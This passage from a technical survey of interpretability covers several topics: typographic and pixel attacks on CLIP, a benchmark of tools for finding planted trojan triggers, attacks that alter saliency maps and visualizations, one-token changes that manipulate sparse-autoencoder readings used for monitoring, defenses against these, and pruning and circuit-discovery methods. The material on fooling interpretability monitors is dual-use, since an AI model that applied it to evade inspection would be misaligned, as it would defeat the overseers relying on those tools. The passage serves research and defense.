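The "shark" attack shows that CLIP responds to text in images, but it doesn't test a description of any neuron. The other three attacks test such descriptions, but only partly. Someone who knew that CLIP responds to text might have thought of "trash" without a description of the neuron, and the attack could also work through other neurons. A stricter test would switch off the described neuron and check whether the attack stops working.

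The errors also depend on which answers CLIP can choose from. If an apple has an "iPod" label stuck to it and the only choices are "apple" and "iPod", neither describes the whole picture. Offering more detailed descriptions greatly reduces such errors, so CLIP may represent both the fruit and the label.

CLIP can be misled by small pixel perturbations as well as by text in an image. *Pixels still beat text* reports that CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images rose from 87.37% to 100% when each image had a sticker naming the correct class. A small pixel perturbation could still override the sticker. In one case, CLIP confidently classified a frog as an automobile despite a sticker with the word "frog".

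### Recovering planted triggers

These researchers all published attacks that worked, so it's hard to tell how often an interpretability tool would miss a weakness. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted the weaknesses themselves. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after altering a small fraction of the data so that each of 12 triggers, known as trojans, would produce a chosen wrong answer. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

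| Type of trigger (four of each) | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant-skin texture gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object naturally present | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

They first tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained a patch trigger, measuring how well each map matched the patch's true location. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. This was an easy version of the task, since someone looking for an unknown weakness would not already have images that trigger it.

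Nine other tools generate or search for images that make the network give the wrong answer, without needing examples of the trigger. Seven came from earlier work, including the 2021 patch method, and two were new, one of them SNAFUE. For each trojan, people looked at ten images from a tool and picked the trigger from eight options. A hundred people did this for each tool, and another hundred did it with the images from all nine together.

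Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time, and no single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The four best tools were the 2021 patch method, a new variant of it, SNAFUE, and one form of feature visualization applied to the output neuron. Visualizing neurons inside the network worked less well, and another common form of visualization showed no convincing success. No tool revealed the style triggers. The combined images did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

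Three of the four leading tools came from research led by Casper, who also led the benchmark, so a comparison by another group would be useful. But if the choice of task favoured those tools, their low scores are even stronger evidence that they are weak. Casper and colleagues note that a planted trigger tends to be a strong association, which may make it easier to find than an ordinary flaw. Real use would also be harder because there would be no list of eight options to choose from. However, twelve triggers in one network are a small sample, and a tool that fails on this task may be useful for something else.

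### Changing a saliency map without changing the answer

An attacker can also target the explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network's weights and predicted class fixed and looked for a small perturbation that changed the saliency map as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ and the same predicted class.}$$

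$I(x)$ is the map, and $D$ measures how different two maps are. The limit is on the largest change to any one pixel. One version of the attack reduced the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moved the map's centre as far as possible, and a third drew the map towards a chosen region.

A two-pixel network shows how this is possible. Its score is $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the larger of the two pixel values, and it outputs "object present" when the score is above 0.3. For the image (0.51, 0.50), the gradient is (1, 0), so the map highlights only the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.01 gives (0.50, 0.51), where the gradient is (0, 1). The map now highlights only the second pixel, although the score is still 0.51.

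Integrated gradients, a popular alternative, averages each pixel's gradient along a path from a reference image to the input, then multiplies it by the change in that pixel. This reduces some problems with plain gradients, but not this one. If the path runs from a black image to (0.51, 0.50), the first pixel has the larger value all the way along, so it gets all the credit. If the path runs to (0.50, 0.51) instead, the second pixel gets all the credit.

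Ghorbani and colleagues attacked plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-10. All three methods could give very different maps for images that looked the same. To find the attacks, they had to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, because a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region, so its derivative is zero and can't be used to work out how to change the map. The perturbations found this way still worked on the original network.

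They also attacked influence functions, which explain an answer by estimating which training examples affected it most. A perturbation could change which photographs seemed most responsible for the classification of a rose or a sunflower, so the problem isn't limited to pixel maps.

In the two-pixel example, both gradient maps are correct, because each shows which pixel would change the score if its value increased slightly. But neither map shows that the network needs that pixel. If a doctor uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy, the map should look much the same for images the doctor cannot tell apart.

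Training can make saliency maps more stable. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained networks on MNIST against perturbations designed to change their maps. Stronger training of this kind made the maps much more robust with little effect on accuracy, and it also made the maps of unaltered images clearer. But a stable map doesn't necessarily explain the network correctly, since an edge detector also produces stable outlines without using the network at all.

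A saliency map can also fail to show the cause of an error. Researchers have trained patches that make a classifier mislabel images while Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, assigns the patches little importance. Each patch was the only change to its image, so it must have caused the error.

### Visualizations of images that never occur

A feature visualization can mislead even if nobody alters the photographs, because the search for the image that most activates a neuron can produce one unlike any natural image. In the earlier two-pixel example, the second pixel was 0 in every natural image, so on those images a neuron that computes $x_1 + 3x_2$ responds the same way as one that computes $x_1$ alone. But among all images of length 1, the one that most activates the first neuron is about (0.32, 0.95), which consists mostly of the second pixel.

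Changing the weight from 3 to −3 doesn't change the neuron's response to any natural image, but it changes the visualization to (0.32, −0.95). Someone who controls the weights can therefore choose much of what the visualization shows without affecting the network's ordinary behaviour. A real classifier's input has many more pixels, so there is far more room to manipulate the visualization this way.

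A visualization therefore needs checking against the natural images that activate the same neuron, a check Engstrom and colleagues made for their robust networks. Adversarial training probably makes visualizations more reliable, because it would reduce the weight of 3 in the example.

### Unstable readings from sparse autoencoders

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAE readings have a similar weakness. They worked with language models, where the smallest possible change is to a single token. They kept the model and its SAE fixed and changed or added one token in a short text, such as a business headline. Some tests tried to change the reading as much as possible, while others tried to make it resemble that of an unrelated text. They compared readings by the overlap between the $k$ most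 active SAE features:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\mathcal{I}_k(z_1)\cap \mathcal{I}_k(z_2)|}{k},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features in the reading $z$. If two texts each activate 50 features and share 10, the overlap is 0.2. In one of their examples, a single changed token doubled the overlap between two unrelated texts. Other tests tried to switch an individual feature on or off.

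Across several models and datasets, such changes could manipulate the SAE readings in most of the settings tested, without notably affecting the language model's own activations. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE readings may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless researchers can make them more stable.

This may be partly because an SAE keeps some features and discards the rest. Suppose an SAE reports only the strongest feature, and two features have readings of 0.51 and 0.50. Lowering the first by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 reverses their order and changes the reported concept, just as a small shift changed the highlighted pixel in the two-pixel network. Comparing the full list of readings before the cut-off would show almost no change.

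A weakness of the measure is Li and colleagues' assumption that texts differing by one token have similar meanings. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and the SAE reading should then change. Such reversals are less likely to explain the results as a whole, because the effect on the model's own activations was small, but people would have to judge whether the meaning had changed in individual cases.

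### Switching off the components that read text

Knowing which components an attack uses can also suggest a defence. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, looked for the parts of CLIP that make it vulnerable to written words in images. They used versions of CLIP that divide an image into patches and collect information from them in a summary token. Attention heads do much of this collecting by moving information between tokens.

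The team trained simple linear classifiers on the summary token after each layer. Information about the pictured object built up gradually, whereas information about written words appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to that area. The average was 27%, compared with the 21% expected if attention were spread evenly, but for a few heads the share was up to about three times that average.

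A head might score highly because it attends more to the bottom of the picture, whether or not there is text, so the team also tested whether the heads caused the errors. Shifting the selected heads' attention away from the image made typographic attacks less effective, and shifting it towards the image made them more effective. These tests used text in random positions, so a bias towards the bottom is unlikely to explain the result.

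To build the defence, Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by this score and switched off their contributions to the summary token one at a time, stopping before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. This affected 6 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 59 of 576 in the largest, and required no retraining.

In the smallest model, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 66.5% on images with misleading text and from 74.8% to 75.3% on ordinary images, narrowing the gap between the two from about 28 points to 9. In another model, the gap narrowed from 36 points to 18, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.06 points. On three collections of real-world typographic attacks, most reported gains were between 6 and 33 points.

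The remaining gaps suggest that some of the text's influence passes through other components. The defence also leaves information about the text in the tokens for individual image patches, so a larger system that uses those tokens could still access it. The defended model is worse at recognising text by design, so it is a poor choice for tasks that depend on signs or documents.

A rival defence, which trains an extra token for CLIP's text input, did better on most of the typographic tests. Switching off heads did better on ordinary images, except on the dataset used to train the rival. All these figures come from the method's developers and from fixed sets of images. They don't show how well the defence would work against text designed to get around it.

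### Training against changes to activations

Latent adversarial training protects internal representations more generally. It divides the network at a chosen layer into an earlier part $h_\theta$, which produces the activations, and a later part $g_\theta$, which turns them into an answer. It then looks for the most damaging change to the activations:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

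The formula is the same as for ordinary adversarial training, except that $\delta$ changes the activations instead of the input. Elimadi's robust versions of GPT-2 small used a simple form of this training, with changes to the token embeddings. A single change to the activations can correspond to many different inputs, so the training may protect against attacks that nobody thought to include. But some changes may correspond to no possible input, and guarding against them could reduce accuracy without any benefit.

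If the limit on the size of changes to the activations is fixed, training error under attack can fall without the network resisting changes to its input any better. For example, a network could double its activations and halve the weights of the next layer. Its answers would stay the same, but a change of a given size to the activations would have half the effect. One way to prevent this is to set the limit relative to the average embedding length, as Elimadi did.

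The pentagon also shows that protecting the later part of a network does not stop the earlier part from amplifying an attack. When only feature 1 is present, the activations lie at the tip of arrow 1, and the boundary with a neighbouring class is 0.59 away, halfway to the tip of that class's arrow. With five features at right angles the distance would be 0.71, so compression makes attacks on the activations only slightly easier. But the pentagon's first layer stretches the best input perturbation by a factor of 1.58, so an attacker who changes the input needs a perturbation of length only 0.37.

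The same geometry helps show whether monosemantic neurons withstand noise better. If two features are represented by arrows at right angles, each aligned with its own neuron, rotating both arrows together by 45 degrees makes the neurons polysemantic but doesn't change the distance between the arrows. Random noise that is equally strong in every direction therefore causes exactly as many errors as before.

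Alignment with the neurons does matter when damage affects one neuron at a time. When only feature 1 is present and the features are aligned, losing feature 1's neuron cuts its reading from 1 to 0, while losing the other neuron has no effect. After the rotation, losing either neuron cuts feature 1's reading to 0.5. The absent feature then reads 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which neuron was lost. If it reads 0.5, the two readings are equal and can no longer be used to identify which feature was present, but if it reads −0.5, they still can.

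An experiment that finds monosemantic networks more robust to noise therefore needs to measure how much their feature directions overlap. If overlap fell along with polysemanticity, lower interference could explain the gain in robustness, even if labelling the neurons contributed nothing.

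## Scoring how much a weight or component matters

Pruning, continual learning and circuit discovery all depend on predicting what happens when one part of a network changes. In pruning, researchers estimate how much the error would rise if they removed a given weight. In continual learning, they estimate how much performance on an old task would drop if training on a new one changed that weight. In circuit discovery, they estimate how much a behaviour would change if one component had a different activation.

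Measuring these effects directly takes a separate run of the network for each part. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B. All three fields therefore estimate the effects from derivatives.

Let $L$ be the loss, the error that training minimizes. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\delta_i$, the loss changes by

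$$\Delta L = \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j} h_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j + \dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$, and the curvature $h_{ii}$ is how fast that gradient changes as the weight moves. The terms $h_{ij}$ describe how moving one weight changes the gradient for another. The $h$ values form a matrix $H$, the Hessian, and the second-order terms add up to $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. The dots stand for higher-order terms, which matter more as the changes get larger.

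### Deleting a weight

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, kept only the second of these terms. They assumed that training had finished, which makes the gradients zero, that weights do not interact, and that the higher-order terms are negligible. Deleting a weight means changing it by $-w_i$, so its score is

$$s_i = \tfrac12 h_{ii}w_i^2 .$$

A weight of 0.5 with curvature 4 scores 0.5, while a weight of 2 with curvature 0.1 scores 0.2. Pruning by size would delete the first weight even though it has the higher score. Pruning by size and pruning by this score agree when all weights have about the same curvature, as *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) points out.

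Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting the lowest-scoring parameters raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones. The sum of the deleted parameters' scores predicted the rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters, but was too low after that, partly because deleted weights interact.

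For example, suppose the loss is $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$ and both weights are 0.5. Every second derivative is 2, so each weight scores 0.25, which is exactly how much the loss rises if we delete that weight alone. But deleting both raises the loss by 1, twice the sum of their scores. And if we delete only the first and raise the second to 1, the loss stays at zero.

*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1993) presents Optimal Brain Surgeon, which uses the whole Hessian to calculate this kind of adjustment. Its score, $w_i^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$, is the increase in error after deleting a weight and adjusting the others. In a nine-weight network trained to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on, pruning by size and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a necessary weight, and retraining could not repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and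 kept the error at zero. Its drawback is the size of the Hessian, which already has about 6.5 million entries for a network like Le Cun and colleagues' digit reader.

### Moving a weight

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, applies the same reasoning to a weight that moves instead of disappearing. After learning task A, the network trains on task B by minimizing

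$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{A,i})^2 .$$

Here $w_{A,i}$ is the weight's value after task A, $F_i$ is its Fisher information, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight to zero adds $\tfrac12 F_i w_{A,i}^2$ to the penalty, which is the Optimal Brain Damage score with $F_i$ in place of the curvature $h_{ii}$. If the Fisher information equals the curvature in the earlier example, moving the first weight by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty, but moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.0125.

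Fisher information measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to a weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|x)}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial w_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The outer average runs over the old task's inputs. The inner one runs over possible answers, each counted according to the probability $p(y|x)$ that the network gives it. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and gives class 1 the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The derivative of the log probability is $1-p$ for class 1 and $-p$ for class 2, so

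$$F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The usual classification loss, the negative log probability of the right answer, has exactly this curvature here. In deeper networks, the two curvatures match if the loss is a negative log probability and the network's probabilities agree with how often each answer is correct, which is roughly true near a good minimum. Hassibi and Stork note that their pruning method also uses Fisher information with such a loss.

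The match holds only for small changes in $w$. If the network gives class 1, the right answer, a probability of 0.999, then $w$ is about 6.9 and $F$ is about 0.001. Moving $w$ to −6.9 reverses the answer and raises the loss by 6.9, but the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ is less than 0.1. The weight gets a low importance score because, at a probability of 0.999, small changes to it barely affect the loss.

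Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar weakness in a network trained to play the Atari game Breakout. Adding noise mainly to weights with low Fisher information lowered the game score less than adding noise equally to all weights, so the Fisher estimates were informative. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, lowered the score just as much as noise added mainly to weights with low Fisher information.

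Many implementations also approximate the Fisher information. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses only the correct answer. In the one-weight example with $p = 0.9$, this gives 0.01 instead of 0.09 if class 1 is always correct. Some software adds the gradients of a batch before squaring them, so gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 cancel out.

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared these versions on CIFAR-10 split into five two-class tasks. Average final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, 83.4% with the batched version and 69.5% without EWC. Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, though its advantage over the empirical Fisher is only about 1.6 standard errors if the 30 runs of each were independent. The best $\lambda$ differed much more between versions than accuracy did. On MNIST,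 the batched version needed a value orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so copying $\lambda$ from another paper can make EWC look much worse than it is.

### Replacing an activation

In circuit discovery, the direct measurement is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, replace one activation $a$ with its value from a corrupted prompt, and record the change in a score $M$ for the behaviour. Attribution patching estimates this change with the first-order term of the expansion:

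$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla_a M .$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. The gradient is useful here because $M$, for example the difference between the scores for two names, is usually not at a minimum. If $M$ instead measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values, it starts at its minimum of zero. All the gradients are then zero, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, so attribution patching scores every component as zero.

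The formula is close to one used earlier for pruning. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) scored each channel of an image network by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, which estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. Optimal Brain Damage drops this first-order term because it averages to about zero after training. Molchanov and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over images, so effects of 0.3 and −0.3 give a score of 0.3 instead of cancelling. Kramár and colleagues cite this work as one source of the approximation behind attribution patching.

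### Flat gradients and integrated gradients

Attribution patching can miss a large effect if the gradient is nearly flat at the clean activation. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first receives $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If corruption changes $s$ from 6 to −6, the attention to that token falls by 0.995. The gradient at 6 gives an estimated fall of only 0.03, and adding the second-order term raises the estimate to just 0.21. Kramár and colleagues found that such errors caused attribution patching to miss important components in Pythia-12B, a language model. They address this by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

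Integrated gradients, the saliency method described earlier, offers a more general remedy. With $m$ points $a_k$ between the clean and corrupted activations, its estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{IG}} = (a_{\text{corrupted}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla_a M(a_k).$$

In the attention example, five evenly spaced points predict a fall of 1.005, close to the true 0.995. The estimate is guaranteed to approach the result of activation patching as the number of points grows, but only if components are moved one at a time, which takes a lot of compute. The version common in circuit discovery, which Elimadi used with five points, moves all the components together, so its scores are not guaranteed to approach the effect of patching each one alone.

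An estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 1 to the score directly and subtracts 0.9 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues make this less likely by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

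### Agreement with real patching

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching in a small model that writes documentation for Python functions. Attribution patching's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and seemed about twice as large as those effects. Random error could explain some of this apparent overestimation, but the outliers they examined did overestimate the effect. Ranking by these estimates still recovered published circuits better than a slower method on two of three tasks.

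Zhang and Wang (2026) tested larger models in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. The table shows each method's average error for the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The last two methods use the same number of backward passes.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
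|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |

The second-order term is the same $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ that pruning uses, applied to activations. It made the Pythia estimates worse because the activations changed too much for a single expansion to describe. Dividing the change into five steps fixed this. Integrated gradients was about as accurate, but at 8 billion parameters it would have taken around 25 GPU-days per task. With enough points, integrated gradients would match real patching exactly, so the error of about 40% that remained for Gemma suggests the score changes too sharply for ten points to capture.

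Despite these errors, attribution patching put roughly 68% to 86% of pairs of heads in the same order as real patching (rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.72). But it ranked one GPT-2 head known to detect repeated words 27th instead of 7th, because it underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang could flag this head without patching it, because its second-order term was larger than its first-order term.

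Attribution patching can also get the sign of an effect wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that control robots. In one of them, attribution patching predicted that directional changes to the input would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but real patching showed a negative effect.

### Redundant and backup components

Even activation patching can miss an important component, because it usually changes only one at a time. Suppose the output is $a_1 + a_2$, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Setting either activation to zero leaves the output at 1, so every method that scores them separately gives each a score of zero. Yet setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. The full Hessian would not reveal this redundancy either, because the output is flat around the clean values, which makes the interaction term $h_{12}$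 zero too.

Some networks also show self-repair, in which a later component becomes active only when an earlier one is missing. Suppose the output is $a + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8 - a)$ and the clean value of $a$ is 1. The second term is a backup that contributes nothing at this value. Setting $a$ to zero activates the backup, so the output drops from 1 to 0.8. Activation patching therefore gives the main component an effect of −0.2, and integrated gradients approaches the same value as the number of points grows. Attribution patching gives −1, the component's full contribution, because the backup is inactive at the clean value. This predicts the effect of ablation poorly, but it better measures what the component contributes on the clean prompt.

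Researchers can find backups by removing the main component and then testing the others. Elimadi checked for backups this way when comparing ordinary and robust versions of GPT-2 small. The ordinary model still had the better partial circuits, but these contained only 10 to 14 components and fell far short of full faithfulness. The check therefore gives little evidence about whether backups affected the much larger circuits that favoured the robust model. Testing every pair in a model with 10,000 components would take about 50 million tests, and testing larger redundant groups would take even more.

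### Similar formulas, different questions

The three scores come from the same expansion, but they answer different questions.

| | Optimal Brain Damage | EWC | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A weight | A weight | An activation |
| New value | Zero | Wherever training on the new task moves it | Its value on the corrupted prompt |
| Effect estimated | Average training loss | Loss on the old task | Score for one behaviour |

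Scoring weights is sometimes similar to scoring activations. If a weight $w$ multiplies an input $x$, deleting the weight changes the network's output for that input exactly as setting the signal $wx$ to zero does. But Optimal Brain Damage averages over the training data, whereas attribution patching uses a chosen set of prompts.

The choice of replacement value can matter more. In the name-choosing task, a component that detects that the sentence is about giving might have the same activation before and after the names are swapped. Attribution patching then scores it zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. Molchanov and colleagues' score could still be high, because it uses zero as the replacement value.

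The choice of data can reverse the ranking of two components. Suppose removing one component raises the loss by 2 on one text in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, while removing another raises it by 0.01 on every text. The average increases are 0.002 and 0.01, so pruning by average loss would remove the first component before the second. But on the texts that need the first component, removing it raises the loss 200 times as much as removing the second.

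## Finding circuits by pruning and by short description

Pruning for efficiency keeps the connections that matter to a network's overall accuracy. The same methods can find circuits if they instead keep the connections that matter to a single behaviour, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. The scores described above rate each connection while all the others are still in place. Pruning removes connections and then measures how much of the behaviour survives, so it can partly account for how connections depend on each other.

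### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a search that researchers had been doing by hand. They treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs (blocks of ordinary neurons). An edge is the route by which one node's output enters a later node's input. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and works backwards:

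1. Run the model on corrupted prompts and store every node's output.
2. Starting with the node closest to the model's output, take one incoming edge and replace the signal on it with the stored one.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts and compare its output probabilities with the full model's. If the difference has grown by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
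4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the node before it.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where $p$ lists the full model's output probabilities and $q$ the circuit's. It is zero when the two agree. If the model gives two names 90% and 10% and the circuit gives them 50% each, it is about 0.37.

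On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the right completion is a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a 262-edge circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. On the name-choosing task, one run kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit, but missed the heads that work against the right answer. A lower threshold recovered those heads but also added many outside the published circuit.

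The threshold limits how much each removal can add to the divergence but not the total, so a hundred removals that each add 0.01 add 1 altogether. The order in which ACDC tests edges can also change which circuit it finds. In the earlier example of redundancy, the output was $a_1 + a_2$, capped at 1, and both activations were 1. If their corrupted values are 0, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still brings the output to 1, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the order changed the result.

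### Learning which edges to keep

Researchers can also choose which parts of the network to keep by optimizing over all of them at once, instead of testing edges one at a time. A mask assigns each part a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and gradient descent adjusts these numbers while the network's own weights stay fixed.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used masks to test whether the language model BERT had learned grammar. The standard test trains a small classifier, or probe, on the model's activations, but the probe might learn the grammar itself. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a subnetwork of BERT that could already do the task, by minimizing

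$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\,\phi * z),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d} P(z_i \neq 0).$$

Here $\phi$ is BERT's weights, $z$ the mask, $d$ the number of mask entries and $y$ the correct label. The first term is the error after masking, and the second is the expected share of the network that remains. During training, each $z_i$ is drawn at random from a distribution that gradient descent adjusts, and it is often exactly 0 or 1. Removed weights are set to zero. Conmy and colleagues adapted this "subnetwork probing" to find circuits by replacing the zeros with corrupted activations and the correct labels with the full model's output.

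Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the mask on edges instead of nodes or weights. In their method, the output of node $i$ is

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big]\Big),$$

where $y_j$ is an earlier node's output on the clean prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted one. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the full model while an extra term pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. Afterwards, every $z_{ji}$ becomes 0 or 1.

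The table compares three methods on a name-choosing task with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit leaves out 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

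Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so the first two methods did worse than guessing. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer edges to match the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit. But that ACDC circuit left out 96.8% of the edges, about the size at which ACDC did so badly here, so both circuits may have been poor accounts of the model. The methods were much closer on a version of the task with a single template.

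Edge Pruning also works on far larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges at this level of detail, on the task of evaluating Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True". Given only an instruction, the full model answered 82% of questions correctly and a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25%. Given three worked examples instead, the full model scored 89.25% and a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%.

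The circuits match the model less closely than these scores suggest. The first circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of prompts. If every answer was either "True" or "False", the model was right and the circuit wrong on about 6.4% of all prompts, and the reverse was true on about 3.6%. A circuit of this size is also hard to explain. Bhaskar and colleagues offer a hypothesis about one pair of attention heads and leave the rest for later work.

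### Training a model to be sparse

ACDC and Edge Pruning look for small circuits in models that were not trained to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

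They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over nodes, meaning individual neurons, attention channels and the points where layers read or write. They froze each removed node at its average activation over the training text. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right completion. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar overall loss.

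Part of that gap may come from how the researchers counted edges. The mask removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes then counts as an edge. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if most are weak. A model with one nonzero weight in ten would have about ten. The comparison therefore reflects both fewer nodes per task and fewer connections per node.

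The circuits are still much easier to read than those from dense models. In the circuit that closes strings, one channel detects the opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. A later attention head uses the first channel to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have only 41 edges in total, including those used for other purposes, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without choosing the task in advance.

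Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because the explanation predicted an error on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

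Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because the fastest hardware multiplies solid blocks of numbers and saves little time when zeros are scattered among them. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

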